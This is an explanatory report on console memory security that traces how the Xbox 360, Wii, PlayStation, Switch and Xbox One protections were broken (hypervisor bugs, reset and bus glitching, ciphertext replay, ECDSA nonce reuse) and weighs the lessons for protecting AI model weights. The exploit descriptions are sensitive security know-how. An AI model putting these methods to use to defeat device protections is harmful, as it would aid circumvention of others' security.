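On the Xbox 360, software asks the hypervisor for a service by making a system call, which includes a 64-bit number identifying the service. The hypervisor checks that the number is valid, then looks it up in a table to find the code to run. In a version of the system software that Microsoft released on 31 October 2006, the hypervisor checked only the lower 32 bits but used all 64 to calculate where in memory to look.

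In the working example from Anonymous Hacker's 2007 disclosure, the lower half of the attacker's number was 70, which passed the check because it rejected only numbers from 97 upwards. The upper half contained a single 1. The hypervisor multiplied the whole number by four because each table entry took up four bytes. This moved the 1 into the top bit of the address, which selected the unprotected pathway. The hypervisor therefore read the location of its next instructions from plaintext that an attacker could write.

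The attackers still had to plant that plaintext and get signed code to make the odd system call. They did both with the graphics chip, which could write anywhere in memory. The game *King Kong* loaded shaders, small programs that run on the graphics chip, without checking whether anyone had altered them, so an altered copy of the disc could include a shader that wrote to memory. The shader changed plaintext data that recorded the state of a paused program, because overwriting encrypted code would only have produced noise. When the operating system resumed the program, the system's own signed code made the call with the attackers' number.

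The attack used a copy of the game and a disc drive with modified firmware. Users had to start the console from the disc every time, until hackers found a way to make the same memory writes with hardware alone. As DeBusschere and McCambridge explain, hackers set the target address for a direct write to memory through a debug port and started the write with the system management controller, a small processor that handles jobs such as the power button and the fans. They needed both because the port could not start the write and the controller could not set its address.

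The exploit bypassed the memory encryption. The bug made the hypervisor read its table through an address with neither encryption nor integrity checking, so the attackers did not have to decrypt anything or forge a check value. The design made the bug more serious, because the bits that the hypervisor failed to check were the same ones that switched protection on and off. Huang wrote at the time that the flaw did not lessen the designers' achievement, and that they had carried out their solution "almost flawlessly".

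Microsoft released a patch on 9 January 2007, six days after the hackers reached the company. The flaw had been in the current software for only 70 days, but it remained useful to attackers for years. Microsoft had built fuses into the processor, and each major update blew some of them so that the console would refuse older software. Hackers got round this by timing a startup check that compared a 16-byte hash one byte at a time. The check's duration differed by about 2,200 microseconds between a right and a wrong guess, so an attacker could find each byte separately. This took at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 tries, compared with up to 2¹²⁸ for guessing the whole hash at once. With the right hash, the console would accept one of the two flawed versions again.

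### The reset glitch hack

Microsoft eventually made the startup code specifically reject both flawed versions. According to Free60's *The Xbox 360 reset glitch hack*, written by the hacker GliGli, every known hack until then had depended on running one of them. In August 2011 GliGli published a method that did not need a software bug.

The console starts in stages, and each stage hashes the next one and compares the result with a stored value before running it. GliGli found that a very short pulse on the processor's reset line disturbed the instruction being executed instead of restarting the processor. If the pulse arrived during the comparison, the comparison tended to return a match, and the processor then ran whatever code the attacker had put in the flash chip.

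The pulse had to arrive at a precise moment, so GliGli slowed the processor down. On the original models, one signal on the circuit board cut its speed by a factor of 128, which made a 100-nanosecond pulse short enough. GliGli sent the pulse from a cheap programmable chip soldered to the board. About one attempt in four succeeded. An unmodified console stops trying to start after five failures, which at that rate would happen 24% of the time (0.75⁵), so GliGli also changed the management controller's firmware to keep restarting until the glitch worked. On the original models this usually took less than 30 seconds. Hackaday's *run unsigned code on any xbox* (2011) noted that the glitch worked on every Xbox 360, including the newer slim models, on which the earlier hardware hack had not worked.

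GliGli defeated the startup check. Memory encryption did not hinder the attack, because the security engine decrypted memory for the attackers' code as it would have for Microsoft's. On the slim models, the altered code started before the console had set up its memory chips.

The slim models encrypted that stage of the startup code in flash storage with RC4, using a different key on each console. RC4 combines the data with a pad bit by bit. GliGli's group guessed correctly that the first few bytes of the code were the same as on older consoles, for which they already had the plaintext. Combining this plaintext with the ciphertext gave them the start of the pad, which they used to encrypt a few instructions of their own. The glitch had disabled the check that would have caught the change, so the console ran these instructions, which were enough to read out its key.

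GliGli called the hack unpatchable because the startup stage he glitched on the slim models did not check the fuses, so Microsoft could not revoke that stage. Giller (2015), in *Implementing Electrical Glitching Attacks*, also describes the hack as generally not patchable. Microsoft did make it less convenient. According to Positive Labs' *Xbox 360 security in details*, an update moved the original models to the slim models' startup sequence, and hackers fell back on a weaker method that slowed the processor by a factor of about three. For almost six years, a successful start could take several minutes.

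The attack became reliable again once hackers went back to the stronger slowdown signal. Leaked circuit diagrams later showed where to find this signal on the slim boards, where it slowed the processor by a factor of 640. The Positive Labs researcher then realised that the console's management controller was connected to the reset line, and that nothing checked the controller's firmware for changes. Modified firmware could therefore make the controller send the pulse. The hack now required only some soldering and a way to rewrite the flash chip, without the add-on chip needed in 2011.

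### Bad Update: replaying ciphertext

Bad Update is the only one of the three attacks that targeted the memory encryption itself. Miceli, known among console hackers as Grimdoomer, released it in February 2025. The user needs a USB stick and a suitable game but does not have to open the console. Free60's *Bad Update Hack* states that the attack works on every model.

Miceli began with a bug in the game *Tony Hawk's American Wasteland* that he could trigger with an altered saved-game file. The bug let him control data but not code, so he had to assemble his first program from fragments of code already in memory, in a chain of just over 28,000 steps. To run his own code, he had to overwrite part of the operating system's code, which was encrypted, so he needed valid ciphertext to put in its place.

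He used the processor to encrypt his code. The hypervisor's functions for reserving encrypted memory gave him two addresses for the same location, one encrypted and one unprotected. He wrote his code to the encrypted address and read the ciphertext back from the unprotected one. He did not know the key or the whitening value, a 10-bit number that the hypervisor changed each time it reused a 64 KB page. But he now had ciphertext for his code that was valid at that address under one of the 1,024 possible whitening values.

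Next he needed genuine code to occupy the same page under the same whitening value. He had the console repeatedly load and unload a small system file, the startup animation. To recognise a match, he had also recorded the ciphertext of 16 bytes that he knew the file contained. When the same ciphertext reappeared in memory, the whitening value had repeated, and he copied his saved ciphertext over the file's code. The processor decrypted it correctly and ran it.

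The page was read-only to the operating system, so Miceli made the hypervisor do the copying too. Its functions for storing and retrieving keys would write to any unprotected address outside the hypervisor's own memory.

The search was short because there were few possible values. Once the hypervisor began choosing them at random, each load had a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching, so a match takes 1,024 loads on average. Half of all searches end within about 710 loads, and only one in a hundred takes more than about 4,700. Miceli reports that his test program took between 30 seconds and a minute.

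Each extra bit in the whitening value would have doubled the search time. At the same pace, a 20-bit value would have taken 8 to 17 hours and a 30-bit value one to two years, and any restart would have forced the attacker to start over. But Microsoft probably had no address bits to spare for a longer value.

Microsoft could have stopped the attack by protecting the startup animation with on-chip check values, as it did the hypervisor, because Miceli's code would not have matched the recorded value. Check values kept in ordinary memory would not have been enough, because Miceli could have replayed them along with the ciphertext. The 2025 attacks on servers exploited a similar weakness.

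### A buffer slightly too large

Miceli controlled the operating system but not the hypervisor, whose memory was authenticated. He needed a case where the hypervisor stored something important in memory that was encrypted but not authenticated, then read it back and used it without checking it. The hypervisor's permanent code almost never did this, but the hypervisor could also run small programs that Microsoft had signed, mostly for system updates. Miceli downloaded about 85 update packages and extracted around 25 of these programs. One of them, which updated part of the startup code, had this flaw.

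This program had to decompress the new startup code, and the decompressor needed a work buffer. Authenticated memory came in slots of 64 KB. The upper part of the address changed from one slot to the next, even where the physical memory was continuous, so code that used a larger buffer would have had to handle the jump between slots. Microsoft's program avoided this by putting anything larger than 64 KB in memory that was encrypted but not authenticated.

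The decompressor worked on 32 KB blocks and reserved space for two, exactly 64 KB. It also needed a small structure for its own records, which pushed the buffer over the limit. With slightly smaller blocks, the whole buffer would have fitted into authenticated memory. The structure was also the part worth attacking, because it contained the address where the decompressor would write its output.

Miceli prepared ciphertext for a false output address that pointed into the hypervisor. He ran the update program repeatedly while a second thread waited for the right whitening value and then overwrote the real address with this ciphertext. The timing was difficult because the change had to reach memory after the program stored the real address and before it used it. The program also had to fetch the address from memory, but it usually found a copy in the processor's 1 MB cache, which the change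 did not affect.

When Miceli won the race, the hypervisor wrote up to 32 KB of decompressed data over part of its own code. The integrity check did not detect the change because the processor had made the write itself and updated the check values to match. Miceli could not choose the data, which was genuine startup code from Microsoft, but the final block contained two instructions that let him write a single byte anywhere. He could use that to take over the hypervisor and switch off its signature checks.

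He watched the hypervisor's ciphertext through the unprotected pathway to see when the final block had been written. He could not decrypt the ciphertext, but he could see which parts had changed, and he could recognize the final block because it was shorter than the others.

The times that Miceli reports show how much of the difficulty came from the race and how much from the encryption.

| What he ran | Reported result |
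|---|---|
| Overwriting operating system code | 30 seconds to a minute |
| Attacking the hypervisor, with the whitening value fixed for testing | 1 to 2 minutes |
| The same with random whitening values | No success in 30 minutes |
| After moving both threads to the same processor core | Race won every 10 to 15 minutes |
| After also locking up half of the cache | Race won every 2 to 3 minutes |
| The complete exploit | About 35% success, taking up to 20 or 30 minutes |

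Random whitening values slowed the attack considerably, because Miceli had to win a difficult race during the rare runs in which the value matched. At a 35% success rate, a user would need about three attempts on average. Miceli thought the timing might improve, though never enough for a permanent hack, and he expected the reset glitch to remain the standard method.

Other hackers soon found easier ways to start the exploit, and it became more reliable. Notebookcheck reports that version 1.2 had an 80% success rate and that the final stage took between 9 seconds and nine and a half minutes in one set of tests. A variant called Bad Avatar starts from the console's own menu and needs no game. Its September 2026 version raised the success rate again, according to *Bad Avatar 1.3 verbessert den XBOX 360 Hack* (2026). Miceli reported the flaw to Microsoft, but in October 2025 the latest system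 software was still the version from November 2019.

In October 2026 Miceli released a permanent software hack after all, using a different method. *How the Peer Pressure softmod broke the Xbox 360 after 20 years* (Rob, 2026) describes it as a series of direct memory writes by devices outside the processor while the console is starting. It relies on the delay of a mechanical hard disk, and it does not work on the last two board designs because Microsoft had changed the southbridge. Such devices had been able to write to memory since 2005, and hackers were still finding uses for this in 2026.

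### Why the encryption lasted so long

The Xbox 360 went on sale in November 2005. The reset glitch compromised every model in under six years, but attackers took a little over 19 years to break the memory that was encrypted but not authenticated. None of these attacks forged a check value or replayed old data in the hypervisor's authenticated memory. The regions that Microsoft protected more strongly appear to have stayed secure for longer.

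Authentication did not keep attackers out of the hypervisor. In 2007 attackers made the hypervisor read from an unprotected address, and in 2025 Miceli made it overwrite itself. Neither attack had to defeat the 16-bit check values, which may have been weak. An integrity check detects changes made outside the processor, but it cannot detect when trusted software writes the wrong data.

The 19 years may also reflect attackers' limited motivation more than the strength of the console's security. Pirates already had modified disc drives, and from 2011 anyone willing to solder could run unsigned software on any model. By 2021 the Positive Labs researcher had sold his spare parts, convinced that the Xbox 360 era was over. When Miceli returned to the console with seven years of professional experience, he found the weakness and built the exploit in about two and a half months.

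Some evidence points the other way. Positive Labs describes a scene that produced new glitching chips throughout the 2010s, and a hack without soldering would have been popular. People did look for one. Miceli had examined many of the hypervisor's functions nearly 15 years earlier without finding anything useful, and he knew of only one software bug that anyone had found in it. A shortage of attackers does not fully explain glitching either. DeBusschere and McCambridge write that most hackers had assumed a glitch would be too difficult or expensive, and that GliGli tried it out of desperation.

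Miceli also had an advantage that nobody had in 2005. He studied the hypervisor's decrypted code and tested his ideas on a console that earlier attacks had opened, where he could watch the hypervisor run and hold the whitening value constant. Memory encryption had helped to hide the hypervisor's code from the first attackers, but once any attack had exposed it, hackers could search it for flaws that affected every other console. Two and a half months is therefore a better estimate than 19 years of how long the encryption could resist a skilled attacker who already had a hacked console, but it probably understates the work for someone starting without one.

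All of these attackers wanted to change what the console ran. The Xbox 360's encryption has a better record against a thief who only wants to read memory, such as one stealing an AI model's weights. Miceli's replay put his own code into encrypted memory without revealing the key. None of the three attacks decrypted memory from outside the processor, though attackers who controlled the software running on it had no need to.

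## PlayStation and Nintendo consoles: other choices about memory

Nintendo and Sony each released a console about a year after the Xbox 360, and like Microsoft, both used main processors from IBM. Neither company encrypted main memory. On both consoles, the first attackers to read protected memory did so by tampering with the wires to the memory chips. None of the main attacks on the Xbox 360 required this.

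### The Wii and a pair of tweezers

The main processor in Nintendo's Wii ran the games, and a smaller processor inside the graphics chip, called Starlet, handled security. Starlet checked signatures, decrypted software and controlled how much memory the main processor could use. The hackers marcan and bushing (2008) describe how their group got past Starlet in *Console Hacking 2008*.

The Wii could also run software for its predecessor, the GameCube. Nintendo did not require signatures on GameCube software, so hackers could run their own, but only in a restricted mode. In this mode, the main processor could reach only the first 16 MB of the console's 64 MB of GDDR3 memory, because a hardware register blocked the other 48 MB. The console did not clear those 48 MB when it changed modes, so they still held whatever Starlet had left there.

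The register limited which addresses the processor could request, but each request still travelled along wires to the memory chip. The hackers bridged some of the chip's address contacts with tweezers, so when the processor requested a permitted address, the chip received a different one and returned data from the blocked area. By changing which contacts they bridged, the hackers moved their 16 MB window across the whole memory. According to WiiBrew's *Tweezer Attack*, they sent the data to a computer through a GameCube controller port.

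The data included Starlet's decrypted software and a store of keys, among them the common key that every Wii used to unlock its software. Nintendo kept this key in permanent storage on the chip, where it was hard to extract, but the hackers' slides list plaintext keys in external memory among Nintendo's mistakes. Hallowizer (2021) questioned this in a 2022 addition to *Talk:Tweezer Attack* because, in several versions of the software, the keys appeared only in Starlet's on-chip memory. The hackers' account deserves more weight because they copied the memory themselves. Nintendo may have moved the keys later.

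Memory encryption would have stopped this attack only if the ciphertext depended on the address. Otherwise, the processor would have decrypted the data for the hackers as it read it. Clearing the memory before entering GameCube mode would also have worked and would have been much cheaper.

The stolen keys and code led to further attacks. With a console's private key, the hackers could sign an altered saved game for *The Legend of Zelda: Twilight Princess*, in which an overlong name for the hero's horse let them run their own code. They also found that the Wii compared hashes using a function meant for text, which stops at the first zero byte. A signature of all zeros therefore matched any file whose hash began with a zero byte, and an attacker could get such a hash by making small changes to a file, in about 256 tries on average. Encryption would not have fixed that bug, though it might have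 kept the code hidden for longer. The group later estimated that Nintendo had made about 30 million consoles before correcting the same bug in the startup code.

### The PlayStation 3's isolated cores

Sony tried to keep its most sensitive secrets out of external memory. The PlayStation 3's processor, the Cell, had one general-purpose core and seven usable smaller cores called SPEs, each with 256 KB of its own memory on the chip. *Stratégies de défense et d'attaque* (Benadjila and Renard, 2015), a paper from France's cybersecurity agency, explains how Sony used the SPEs for security.

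An SPE could enter an isolated mode that closed 248 KB of its memory to the rest of the chip, including the hypervisor. The remaining 8 KB stayed open for passing messages. The main core could stop an isolated SPE or give it new code, but the hardware erased the SPE's memory first. Sony used this mode to run its loaders, the programs that decrypted and checked the hypervisor, the operating system and games. The hardware decrypted the first loaders with a key that was unique to each console and that no software could read.

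Benadjila and Renard contrast Sony's approach with that of Microsoft, which trusted its hypervisor and protected the memory it ran in. Sony trusted the isolated cores instead and left the hypervisor largely outside the trusted part of the system, so the hypervisor did not check signatures or stop the operating system from running data as code.

Sony's approach suited keys and small programs. All seven SPEs together had less than 2 MB of memory, so games had to use external memory, as would anything the size of an AI model's weights.

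### Conflicting accounts of the PlayStation 3's main memory

DeBusschere and McCambridge list "Encrypted Memory" among the PlayStation 3's security features, but Benadjila and Renard state that Sony did not encrypt the console's main memory, because the critical code ran on the SPEs. The hackers who broke the console's security agree with Benadjila and Renard. *Console Hacking 2010*, by bushing, marcan and colleagues (2010), compares four consoles and lists memory encryption only for the Xbox 360. A speaker says that none of the others had it in the transcript of the same talk, Chaos Communication Congress' *Console Hacking 2010, PS3 Epic Fail* (2010).

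The evidence against memory encryption is much stronger. The French paper relies on public material and may have drawn on the hackers' work, so the two sources are not fully independent, but both explain the design in detail. DeBusschere and McCambridge offer only an entry in a list. They may have meant the console's software, which Sony encrypted in storage but the loaders decrypted before placing it in memory.

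Sony did encrypt the hard disk, but early models encrypted every sector in the same way, without mixing in its address. An owner could therefore copy a film onto the disk, see which sectors changed, and overwrite them with encrypted data from elsewhere on the disk. When the owner copied the film back, the console decrypted the substituted data.

### Hotz's glitch of the memory bus

George Hotz, known for hacking the iPhone, broke into the PlayStation 3's hypervisor in January 2010. He started from Linux, which Sony then allowed owners to install. The hypervisor confined Linux by controlling its page tables, which map addresses to memory. Linux could read its own tables but could change them only through the hypervisor.

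Hotz's program requested a block of memory and many table entries pointing to it. When the program released the block, the hypervisor began cancelling the entries. These changes went into the processor's cache first and reached memory afterwards. As the processor wrote them to memory, Hotz pressed a button on an FPGA board, which held the memory bus low for 40 nanoseconds, according to Hackaday's *ps3 exploit released* (2010). If the pulse spoiled a write, the old entry stayed in memory and Linux could still use a block that the hypervisor had recorded as free.

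The program then requested new page tables until the hypervisor placed one in that block. A hypervisor function revealed each table's location, so the program could detect when this happened. Linux could then write anything to the table, and it used this to gain access to all of memory, including the hypervisor's. Benadjila and Renard report that the attack worked after roughly ten attempts.

Hotz's pulse lasted 128 cycles of the processor's 3.2 GHz clock, too long to target an individual write, but any surviving entry was enough. Huang's equipment had to keep up with the bus he tapped on the first Xbox, while Hotz and the Wii hackers only had to disturb theirs. An attacker who can touch the wires may therefore be able to disturb a bus that is too fast to record.

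Encryption alone would not have stopped Hotz, because a lost write leaves the old ciphertext in place, which has the same effect as a replay. If a check value had been stored next to the data, its update could have been lost in the same write. On-chip check values like the Xbox 360's would have revealed the lost write if they had covered the page table.

The PlayStation 3 exploit let hackers copy the hypervisor and make Sony's loaders decrypt other system files. They could not read the loaders, which kept their keys secret inside the isolated SPEs, and they could not alter the startup sequence or run pirated games. Threatpost's *Inside the PlayStation 3 Exploit* reports the security analyst Nate Lawson as saying that the attack defeated all of the console's protections, which overstates its effect.

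### How the rest of the PlayStation 3's security failed

Sony removed Linux from existing consoles in response. Later in 2010, a commercial USB device called PSJailbreak let owners run pirated games. It first reported one length for a block of data and then a length of zero, which made the operating system read leftover memory that the device had filled in advance.

That December, bushing and colleagues revealed a mistake in Sony's signatures. The signature scheme, ECDSA, needs a fresh secret number k for each signature, and Sony had used the same one every time. For two files with hashes h₁ and h₂, the signatures contain a shared value r, derived from k, and the values

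s₁ = (h₁ + r·d) / k and s₂ = (h₂ + r·d) / k

where d is Sony's private key and all arithmetic is modulo a known prime. Subtracting one from the other removes d and gives k = (h₁ − h₂) / (s₁ − s₂). Anyone can then calculate d = (s₁·k − h₁) / r and sign software as Sony. Memory encryption could not have prevented this, because the calculation uses only the signatures and hashes.

The PlayStation 3 lasted more than three years before Hotz's attack, longer than the Xbox 360 did before the King Kong exploit. Steil argued in the 2010 talk that hackers had little reason to attack a console that already ran Linux. He counted instead from when Sony released a model without Linux and got 12 months, the same as for the Xbox 360. The time to the first break is therefore weak evidence about the value of encrypting memory.

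The exposed memory bus is still useful to attackers. PS3 Developer wiki's *Vulnerabilities* records that developers recreated Hotz's glitch in 2025 on the last hardware design and recent system software, and calls it unpatchable. In January 2026, Time Extension's *History In The Making* reported that a modification using a Raspberry Pi Pico, a microcontroller board, lets late PlayStation 3 models run altered system software and Linux. Notebookcheck's *An 'updated' PS3 hardware mod unlocks CELL and RSX overclocking* adds that owners of the final model had only weaker software exploits for nearly a decade before that.

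### The PlayStation 4: a slower way in

Sony has not published a description of the PlayStation 4's memory protection, but a remark by the hacker marcan suggests that the memory was unencrypted. In his 2016 talk, as transcribed on the subtitling site Amara, he says that an attacker who could write to the memory bus would "basically own the entire thing". He considered the bus exploitable but very fast.

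His group chose PCIe, a connection between chips that tolerates delays and lets attached devices read and write memory directly. According to PSDevWiki, the group intercepted this connection on a console running its launch software and copied the kernel, the core of the operating system, out of memory. Memory encryption would have blocked this attack if attached devices received only ciphertext, as they did when reading encrypted memory on the Xbox 360, but not if the memory controller decrypted data for every device.

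Most later attackers needed no hardware. They usually exploited a bug in the web browser and then another in the kernel, as described in *Console Hacking 2016* (marcan42, 2016). fail0verflow's *The First PS4 Kernel Exploit* describes an early kernel bug that let an attacker make the kernel treat one type of object as another. Prado also describes PPPwn, an attack through the console's network software. Memory encryption would not have helped against any of these attacks, because they took over software on the processor itself.

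The PlayStation 4 also had a security co-processor, but according to marcan's slides, attackers could "just ignore" it. Two console researchers interviewed by Help Net Security explain that the kernel controlled communication with the co-processor, so anyone who had taken over the kernel could change the requests. The console had no hypervisor to protect the kernel.

### The PlayStation 5 and execute-only memory

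Sony added a hypervisor to the PlayStation 5 that rejects changes to the kernel's code or the processor settings protecting it. The two researchers also describe strict limits on direct memory access by devices, which Sony can enforce because it chooses all the console's hardware. These limits should make an attack like the PCIe interception much harder.

The processor also supports execute-only memory, which holds code that software can run but not read as data. On most computers, a program that can run code can also read it, so an attacker who takes over the kernel can copy the kernel's code and search it for more bugs. On the PlayStation 5, trying to read this code causes a crash, and the hypervisor prevents an attacker in the kernel from turning the protection off.

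Execute-only memory prevents software running on the processor from reading code, but unlike memory encryption, it does not hide that code from someone tapping the wires outside the processor. If the PlayStation 5 stores its kernel in plaintext, an attacker who could read the memory chips would still get a copy. Sony has not disclosed whether it encrypts the console's memory, and the researchers' account of its defences does not mention encryption.

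Attackers have again relied on software. Prado describes a chain of five bugs that starts from the console's support for interactive Blu-ray discs. In October 2024 the researcher SpecterDev presented Byepervisor, a hypervisor exploit that works on system software up to version 2.50, according to *PS5* (2024) on the console-hacking site wololo.net. Encrypting external memory would not have fixed these bugs either.

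### The Switch's boot ROM

Nintendo has not said whether the Switch encrypts its main memory, and Prado's account of the console's security does not mention it. The flaw in the original model's boot ROM made the question largely irrelevant.

An attacker connects two pins at the side of the console to start its USB recovery mode, then sends a message that is too long for the receiving buffer. The excess data overwrites the address the processor returns to after handling the message, so the processor jumps to the attacker's code. This code runs from memory on the processor chip, so the attack does not touch external memory. It runs before the console has checked any signature or run any software that might set up encryption.

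### Keeping secrets inside the chip or package

Several of these consoles kept keys on the processor chip, where an attacker on the memory bus could not see them. This worked less well if software could read the keys. On Nintendo's Wii U, hackers glitched the main processor's reset line until the processor ran their code. It skipped some instructions and lost some writes, so the hackers had it write each part of the keys to memory four times and then pieced the results together by hand, according to fail0verflow's *Console Hacking 2013* (2013).

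The PlayStation 3's hardware key was safer because no software could read it. However, Sony's factories had encrypted the first loaders with that key, so Sony could not replace the loaders on consoles it had already sold. Keys can also leak without any software reading them. PSDevWiki reports that researchers recovered key material from the PlayStation 4's southbridge by measuring its power use.

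Sony's PlayStation Vita handheld is a closer precedent for AI accelerators, because Sony made its memory physically hard to reach. *hacking the ps vita* (yifan.lu, 2015) reports that a cross-section of the chip shows the memory stacked on top of the processor, which ruled out simply tapping the connection between them. yifan.lu found a software flaw instead, and in June 2015 it was still the only known way to run native code on the console. The Vita suggests that putting memory in the package can steer hobbyists towards software attacks. It is weak evidence about a well-funded laboratory, which could afford to open the package.

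The table compares the first major break of each console, excluding disc-drive modifications that only let it play copied games. For the Xbox One, it includes the boot ROM attack described in Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*.

| Console | Memory protection | First major break | Through external memory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox | No encryption | Key read from a link between chips, 2002 | No |
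| Xbox 360 | Encrypted code; authenticated hypervisor | King Kong exploit, 2007 | Partly: the graphics chip altered plaintext in memory |
| Wii | No encryption; a register limited access | Tweezer attack, about 2007 | Yes |
| PlayStation 3 | No encryption; loaders in isolated cores | Hotz's glitch, 2010 | Yes |
| PlayStation Vita | Memory stacked on the processor | Software flaw | No |
| PlayStation 4 | Apparently no encryption | Kernel copied over PCIe, then browser and kernel bugs | Partly: a device read memory over PCIe |
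| Xbox One | Encrypted games in memory | Kernel exploit, 2024; boot ROM glitch, 2026 | No |
| Switch | Encryption not publicly documented | Boot ROM flaw, 2018 | No |
| PlayStation 5 | Execute-only kernel code; encryption not publicly documented | Software bugs, including a hypervisor exploit presented in 2024 | No |

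## The Xbox One: design, costs and the 2026 break

Hackers had broken into the Wii and the PlayStation 3 by tampering with the wires to their memory chips. The team that designed the Xbox One, which Microsoft released in November 2013, assumed that owners would try this on every wire in the console. Tony Chen led the development of the console's security from 2011 to 2013, according to a profile on Microsoft's website. He first explained the design in a public talk in October 2019. Much of what outsiders know about the console's memory comes from notes that the firmware company 3mdeb wrote on his talk.

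### Trusting one chip

Chen's team trusted only the processor chip, because they judged that nobody could alter its 28-nanometre circuits at a price that made sense for a games console. An owner could replace any other part with a device that imitated it, so the team assumed that an attacker could forge data from the flash chip, hard drive, disc drive and DRAM, and tamper with the signal on every pin of the processor.

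This was stricter than Microsoft's earlier approach. Microsoft had trusted a link between two chips on the first Xbox and the disc drive on the Xbox 360.

A custom chip that Microsoft developed with AMD made the new rule practical by putting the main processor cores and the graphics processor on the same piece of silicon. According to GfxSpeak's *Microsoft talks Xbox One and Kinect at Hot Chips*, all the processors on the chip shared one memory. Encryption circuits between the chip and its memory could therefore serve the graphics processor too, unlike those on the Xbox 360.

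The chip also contained a small security processor, which started before the main cores. *Platform Security processor (AMD PSP)*, a page of hobbyists' notes by Emily, Torus and tuxuser, places it on the processor die, as do accounts from 2026, though 3mdeb calls it a separate chip. The security processor used fuses to reject outdated software and recorded a hash of each stage of the startup sequence. It also controlled the keys and made each one available only during the stage that needed it, so an attacker who took over a later stage could not get the earlier keys. For example, the key that 3mdeb calls the global key protected the first bootloader and was available only while the boot ROM was running.

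The operating system could request operations that used the security processor's keys, but it could not read those keys. To open an encrypted game file, it apparently sent the file's header to the security processor, received a key for that one file and did the rest of the decryption itself. Emily and her co-authors mark part of this as an assumption. If they are right, an attacker who controlled the operating system could have collected the keys to individual games, but not the keys that protected those game keys.

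Microsoft distributed the operating system in read-only packages, and updates replaced packages instead of modifying them. Switching the console off and on therefore returned its system software to a known state.

### Ten games, or about $600

3mdeb reports that Microsoft wanted an attack on the Xbox One to cost more than ten games, or about $600. Chen's team did not try to make the console unbreakable. An owner who expected to copy fewer than ten games would save money by buying them, but someone who planned to copy a hundred would still save money by attacking the console. The target therefore protected Microsoft's income from most customers, but not all. Huang had reasoned similarly about the first Xbox.

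His own attack on that console had shown that the calculation only works if every owner has to bear the cost. An add-on board that sells for $40 makes copying worthwhile, however much its inventor spent. Chen's target therefore also required that breaking one console not make the others cheap to break.

Microsoft limited how far a break could spread by making most of the software replaceable. RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the abstract of a conference talk by security researcher Markus Gaasedelen, describes layers of software that Microsoft signed and protected separately, with keys that changed over time. Breaking one version did not let an attacker decrypt or run future updates and games. In a summary of the talk on the forum Hacker News, mike_hearn explains that Microsoft could patch anything that ran after the boot ROM, and that its Xbox Live servers could detect which consoles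 had installed the patch. A software exploit would still work on every console running the same version, but owners who kept that version would lose access to online play and new games.

The team did not try to keep out well-equipped laboratories. According to 3mdeb's notes, it assumed that attackers would not spend thousands of dollars on the tools chipmakers use to analyse and debug their own products. The notes also describe a group that bought several consoles, stripped the chip layer by layer and worked out where to drill to disable its protections. 3mdeb calls this attack successful, but Chen's abstract states that nobody had cracked the console for piracy or cheating. Both could be true if the group got into the chip but produced nothing an ordinary owner could use.

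Even so, expensive laboratory work can make later attacks cheaper. According to mike_hearn, someone obtained the boot ROM's code by imaging the chip with an electron microscope and converting the pictures into bits. Attackers only have to pay for such work once, so a limit of $600 per console offers no protection against it.

Microsoft also gave hobbyists less reason to attack the Xbox One. Its developer mode let owners install their own software, such as emulators and home-made games, at first for a small fee and later for free. The mode did not let them play copied Xbox games. As Steil argued about Linux on the PlayStation 3, pirates can reuse whatever hobbyists discover, so satisfying the hobbyists also deprives the pirates of skilled help.

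### What happened to data in DRAM

TechInsights (2013) took apart an Xbox One and found 16 DDR3 memory chips, 8 GB in total, on the circuit board around the processor. An attacker could therefore reach them, as on earlier consoles. GfxSpeak gives this memory's bandwidth as 30 to 68 GB/s, depending on whether the hardware had to keep it consistent with the processor's caches. Another 32 MB of memory on the processor chip supplied up to 204 GB/s.

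The on-chip memory reduced the amount of data that needed encryption, because an attacker outside the chip cannot tap it and games could use it for the data that the graphics processor read and wrote most often. Even if Microsoft encrypted everything in DRAM, the encryption circuits never had to handle more than 68 GB/s, a quarter of the combined peak bandwidth of DRAM and on-chip memory.

According to 3mdeb, the processor encrypted games in DRAM with a different key from the one that protected them on disc, which limited the damage if an attacker found either key. Every console that plays a given disc must be able to decrypt the same data, so an attacker could use the disc's key anywhere. A memory key only has to work on one console until that console is switched off. The Xbox One may have generated new memory keys at every start, as the Xbox 360 did, but 3mdeb's notes do not cover this.

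It is also unknown whether the encryption covered graphics traffic. A game file contains pictures and sounds as well as code, so 3mdeb's notes, read literally, would include textures. But the notes do not mention textures that games unpack and rearrange after loading, or images that the graphics processor writes. The graphics processor was on the trusted chip, so Microsoft could have encrypted this traffic, but that is not evidence that it did.

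Even less is known about authentication. Chen's premise that DRAM cannot be trusted suggests that the console checked at least its most privileged code, as the Xbox 360 had. How it did so, how much memory the check covered and whether it prevented replay are unknown, as are the chip area, power and delay that the protection added.

### From 68 to 560 GB/s

More is known about the later models, although mostly from brief entries in slides. The Xbox One X, released in 2017, lacked the first model's 32 MB of on-chip memory. It instead used faster external memory with a peak of 326 GB/s, of which engineers had achieved 285 GB/s in the laboratory, according to *Hot Chips* (Cutress, 2017), a live report on a Microsoft presentation. Graphics data that had stayed on the chip in 2013 now had to cross the circuit board. Encrypting all the traffic would have required circuits almost five times as fast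 as on the first model.

*Hardening with Hardware* (Weston, 2018) lists memory encryption and an integrity check "capability" among the One X's hardware features, but does not specify which memory either feature covered. Weston, who managed device security at Microsoft, was arguing that computers should resist attackers with physical access, a goal that an old rule of computer security treats as hopeless.

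In his notes, Cutress reports that the One X's processor cores waited up to 20% less time for main memory on average than its predecessor's, but he does not mention encryption. If the One X encrypted more data, other improvements more than made up for any extra delay.

The best-documented case is the Xbox Series X of 2020. *Xbox Series X System Architecture* (Andrews and Grossman, 2020) summarises its memory security as "full BW [bandwidth] crypto, integrity check regions". Andrews was also one of the inventors named on the Xbox 360's memory patents. Of the Series X's 16 GB of GDDR6 memory, 10 GB ran at 560 GB/s and the other 6 GB at 336 GB/s (Paternoster, Maki and colleagues, 2021, *XBOX SERIES X SoC*).

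A console needs this much bandwidth mainly for graphics, so circuits that encrypt at the full rate almost certainly cover graphics data. The phrase describes what the hardware can do, but not whether Microsoft keeps all the memory encrypted all the time. It is still the strongest evidence from any console that encryption can keep up with fast graphics memory.

AES encrypts 16 bytes at once, so 560 GB/s amounts to 35 billion blocks a second, about 52 times the rate the Xbox 360's engine needed. The Series X divides its memory into 20 channels, each carrying 28 GB/s, or 1.75 billion blocks a second. Twenty circuits, one per channel, would be enough if each accepted a new block on every clock cycle and ran at 1.75 GHz, slightly below the 1.825 GHz of the console's graphics processor. Microsoft has not confirmed that the console uses AES for this purpose or arranges the circuits this way.

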